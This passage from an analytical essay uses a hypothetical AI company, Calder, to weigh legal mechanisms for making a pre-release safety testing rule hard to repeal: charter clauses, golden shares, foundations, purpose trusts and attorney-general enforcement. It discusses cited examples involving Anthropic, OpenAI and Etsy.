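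A PBC charter is harder to change, but the wording of the rule matters a great deal. If Calder made the rule part of its public benefit, its directors would only have to balance it against shareholders' returns, and they could decide that $800 million of lost sales outweighed the danger. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

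Calder should therefore put the rule in a separate clause, as an absolute limit on what the company may do. A shareholder could then argue that the release breached the charter, however carefully the directors had balanced the competing interests. The shareholder would probably not need the 2% stake that suits over balancing require. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to stop a corporation from conducting unauthorised business, although it is uncertain whether one release would qualify.

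Founders often get the opposite advice. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2022) quotes guidance from B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies socially minded companies, that recommends naming a general purpose and leaving out the means of achieving it, because the means may change as the company grows. This is sensible for a clothing company that may switch to better materials, but an AI developer that followed it would leave out the part of its promise that someone could enforce.

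Calder's board could still evade a flat limit by licensing the model to a partner whose charter has no such rule. The partner would release it and pay Calder a share of the revenue. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover subsidiaries, partners and anyone else who receives the model. Even then, enforcement would depend mainly on a shareholder willing to sue to uphold a rule that lowers profits.

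If a foundation controlled Calder, a rule in the foundation's charter would bind the foundation's board, not the company's managers. The foundation's board would have to use its votes to stop a release, and replacing Calder's directors can take weeks. It would be safer to put the rule in Calder's own charter as well, and to require the foundation to vote against removing it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must already do something similar if anyone proposes to narrow the company's objects.

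State supervision could be more useful for this rule than for a broad purpose. Danish officials don't overrule a company's business decisions, but a foundation that knowingly allowed a release without the tester's confirmation would have broken its charter. An official could establish the breach without assessing the model. The foundation's directors could avoid asking questions and then claim that they had learned of the release too late. The charter should therefore require Calder to give them, say, 30 days' notice of every release.

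A purpose trust could make the rule even harder to repeal, because its terms can forbid the trustees, the founder and the protector to change it. But much depends on who can enforce those terms. Anthropic's trust agreement reportedly gives this right to the company and to stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. At Calder, the company and those stockholders would all lose money from the delay, so they would have more reason than an independent protector to ignore a breach.

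The trustees could also leave the rule's wording unchanged and accept a tester unlikely to object. A firm that earned 80% of its income from Calder would still count as an outside tester. The trust could prevent this by choosing the tester itself, paying the fee from money Calder set aside in advance, and refusing anyone who did other work for the company.

### How a golden share works

European governments used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a say in companies they were privatising. Thomas explains how some American founders have since combined the idea with the PBC. By 2021, only two American companies were using this version: Ziel, which makes clothing to order, and Creative Action Network, which sells products with artists' designs.

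The model gives votes to managers, returns to investors and vetoes to an independent foundation. Managers and other insiders hold the voting shares, which generally pay no dividends. They can pass these shares only to other insiders, and when they leave, the company buys them back at par value, typically a fraction of a cent each. Insiders can also hold nonvoting shares with a capped claim on profits, for example 10%.

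Investors hold preferred shares, which don't let them elect directors, though the company may need their approval for extraordinary steps such as a merger. They can receive dividends, and the company can buy them out at a fixed multiple of what they paid. Suppose investors put in $1 million and are due $5 million, and the company spends 30% of its after-tax profit on buying them out. If that profit is $2 million a year, the company pays them $600,000 a year and owes them nothing more after just over eight years.

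The foundation holds the golden share, which carries no ordinary votes and no claim to profits. The foundation can veto a sale or liquidation of the company, a change to the public benefit, and any change that would give votes to outsiders or profits to the voting shares. It cannot have owners or other economic beneficiaries, and the people who run it cannot profit from its decisions. The Purpose Foundation offers to hold golden shares for companies, and its charter obliges it to veto such changes.

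No court had ruled on the whole model when Thomas wrote. Thomas expects Delaware courts to accept the split between votes and returns, since Snap sold nonvoting shares to the public in 2017. The foundation's vetoes also look sound, unless they cover bankruptcy filings. The limits on transferring shares are less certain, because Delaware courts have struck down restrictions whose only purpose was to keep the current owners in place. A company could instead reserve the right to match any outsider's offer, but it would have to pay the market price.

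The online marketplace Etsy shows what a golden share can and cannot prevent. It went public in 2015 with a social mission. Two years later, after investors complained about slow growth, the board replaced the chief executive. The company then disbanded the team responsible for its mission, and its share price rose by more than 2,100% over the next four years. A golden share would have kept voting shares away from the public. But managers who lost interest in the mission on their own could still have disbanded the team, because doing so requires neither a shareholder vote nor the foundation's consent.

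Thomas's main worry is that the model does not make managers pursue the mission. Under the usual terms, a company could abandon its mission in its daily business while the foundation protected the mission's wording. A related concern is that nobody outside the company could then remove the managers, because investors cannot vote in elections and the foundation can only block listed changes. Managers can also raise their own pay, because the only shareholders who vote on it are insiders. The founder of Ziel reported that many investors were reluctant to accept non-voting shares.

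Thomas suggests linking investors' rights to measured results to give managers a reason to pursue the mission. An independent expert would check the company's progress against targets in its founding documents. If the company missed them, investors could vote in the next election of directors or demand faster repayment. This might work for a clothing company whose investors care about the environment. But at Calder, most investors would want the early release, so giving them votes after a breach would reward the breach. The right to elect new directors should go to the foundation instead.

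The usual veto list covers sales of the company and charter amendments, so Calder would also have to add product releases. The new veto could bar any release above the threshold without the tester's written confirmation or the foundation's consent. Thomas considers dependence on a foundation less risky when the foundation has no discretion, and Calder's could be required to refuse consent whenever the confirmation was missing.

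Managers would still control the first test. They could run it without the software tools that customers will have, record 38 completed tasks instead of 55, and tell the foundation that the rule did not apply. To prevent this, the foundation would need access to models before release and the right to order its own test. It would then become a small safety regulator, which needs far more money and skill than a body that only blocks sales.

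### Should anyone lock a rule like this?

A threshold that seems sensible today may soon be wrong. In two years, ordinary search engines might help people with 45 of Calder's 100 tasks, and the rule would then hold back models that added little danger. The rule could also let through a dangerous model that completed only 35 tasks but was unusually good at the hardest ones.

The best reply is to lock the procedure but allow the threshold to change. Calder's charter could require a published threshold, an outside test and written confirmation, but leave the number to a separate document. The board could tighten the threshold at any time, but would need the foundation's consent to loosen it and would have to publish its reasons 60 days in advance. The foundation could adopt a standard like the one Danish authorities use for outdated charters and agree only if the old threshold had become clearly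 unsuitable.

This moves much of the power to whoever approves the number. Someone must also decide what happens when test results are unclear, and Anthropic gave unclear results as one reason for dropping its pledge. If an inconclusive test blocks release, Calder will sometimes hold back a safe model. But if it allows release, Calder has a reason to run poor tests. For a danger as serious as a biological weapon, blocking release is the better default, as long as Calder can pay for a second test.

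A company could also protect itself against a bad rule by letting shareholders override it. According to a paper covered in Fortune (2026), Anthropic is a better model than OpenAI, and the key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors holds a power of termination. But Calder's investors could use such a power against a good rule that cost them money, so it would suit Calder only if the foundation or a court also had to agree.

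Stewards may also lack the expertise to apply the rule. Anthropic's current trustees include no career AI safety researcher. Thomas warns that no founding document can guarantee sound judgement, and that a change of staff alone could leave a foundation unfit to make decisions that require it. A steward who misunderstood a test might block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

A narrow rule reduces this problem, because Calder's stewards would not have to judge the safeguards themselves. They would need to choose a competent tester and check that it had the access and time it asked for. They would still need some technical knowledge, since an independent tester could still be bad at the job. One answer is to reserve at least one steward's seat for someone with experience of testing AI systems. Another is to require a second tester to review a sample of the first one's work.

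The objection about competition is the hardest to answer. If Calder waits four months while its rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, a criminal can use the rival's model. Calder loses $800 million, and the public may be hardly any safer. The rival could also use its extra revenue to build the next model, leaving Calder further behind.

How much this problem matters depends on the danger. Calder's delay would do little good if an attack needed only one badly protected model and the rival's was already available, but it would do more if Calder's model were noticeably more capable. A locked rule at least prevents Calder's leaders from deciding alone that the rival leaves them no choice.

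Calder could add an exception for when a comparable model is already public, as long as the outside tester, not the board, decided what counted as comparable. But if every developer had that exception, the least careful one could release its model first and trigger the exception for all the others. A law that covered all developers would avoid this. Without such a law, a lock could still make an agreement between companies easier to reach, because each would have more reason to believe the others could not quietly withdraw. That is the best argument for a company to bind itself before its rivals do, but it assumes that at least some of them are willing to follow.

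Founders may also use a mission to entrench themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' special voting power. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could keep their say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. This arrangement protects the mission as long as the founders believe in it, but they would keep their power even if they stopped.

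Some evidence suggests that investors do well under founders' control at first. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies are better able to insist on extra votes. Legal research that Thomas cites suggests that the costs of such structures grow over time while the benefits fade, which a three-year comparison would not show.

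Calder can lock in its safety rule without keeping its founders in control permanently. It could end their extra votes after ten years and leave the golden share in place. Investors could then replace bad managers but could not delete the rule. But the new directors might be hostile to the rule and look for ways around it, so its wording would matter more once the founders had gone.

Giving a public official the right to sue would help with several of these problems, because an official does not depend on the founders' goodwill or the company's profits. Thomas mentions a 2016 proposal by Michael Hacker to let state attorneys general oversee the public benefits of benefit corporations, but doubts that legislators will pass such reforms. A company can partly achieve this by contract, as OpenAI did in its agreement with California. An attorney general might ignore a vague complaint that Calder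 had neglected humanity, but a missing confirmation from a named tester would be much easier to prove in court.

Officials can also agree to weaken a rule. A commentator in Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI would need the consent of officials it does not appoint or pay, whereas Calder's board could drop a rule in a company policy on its own.
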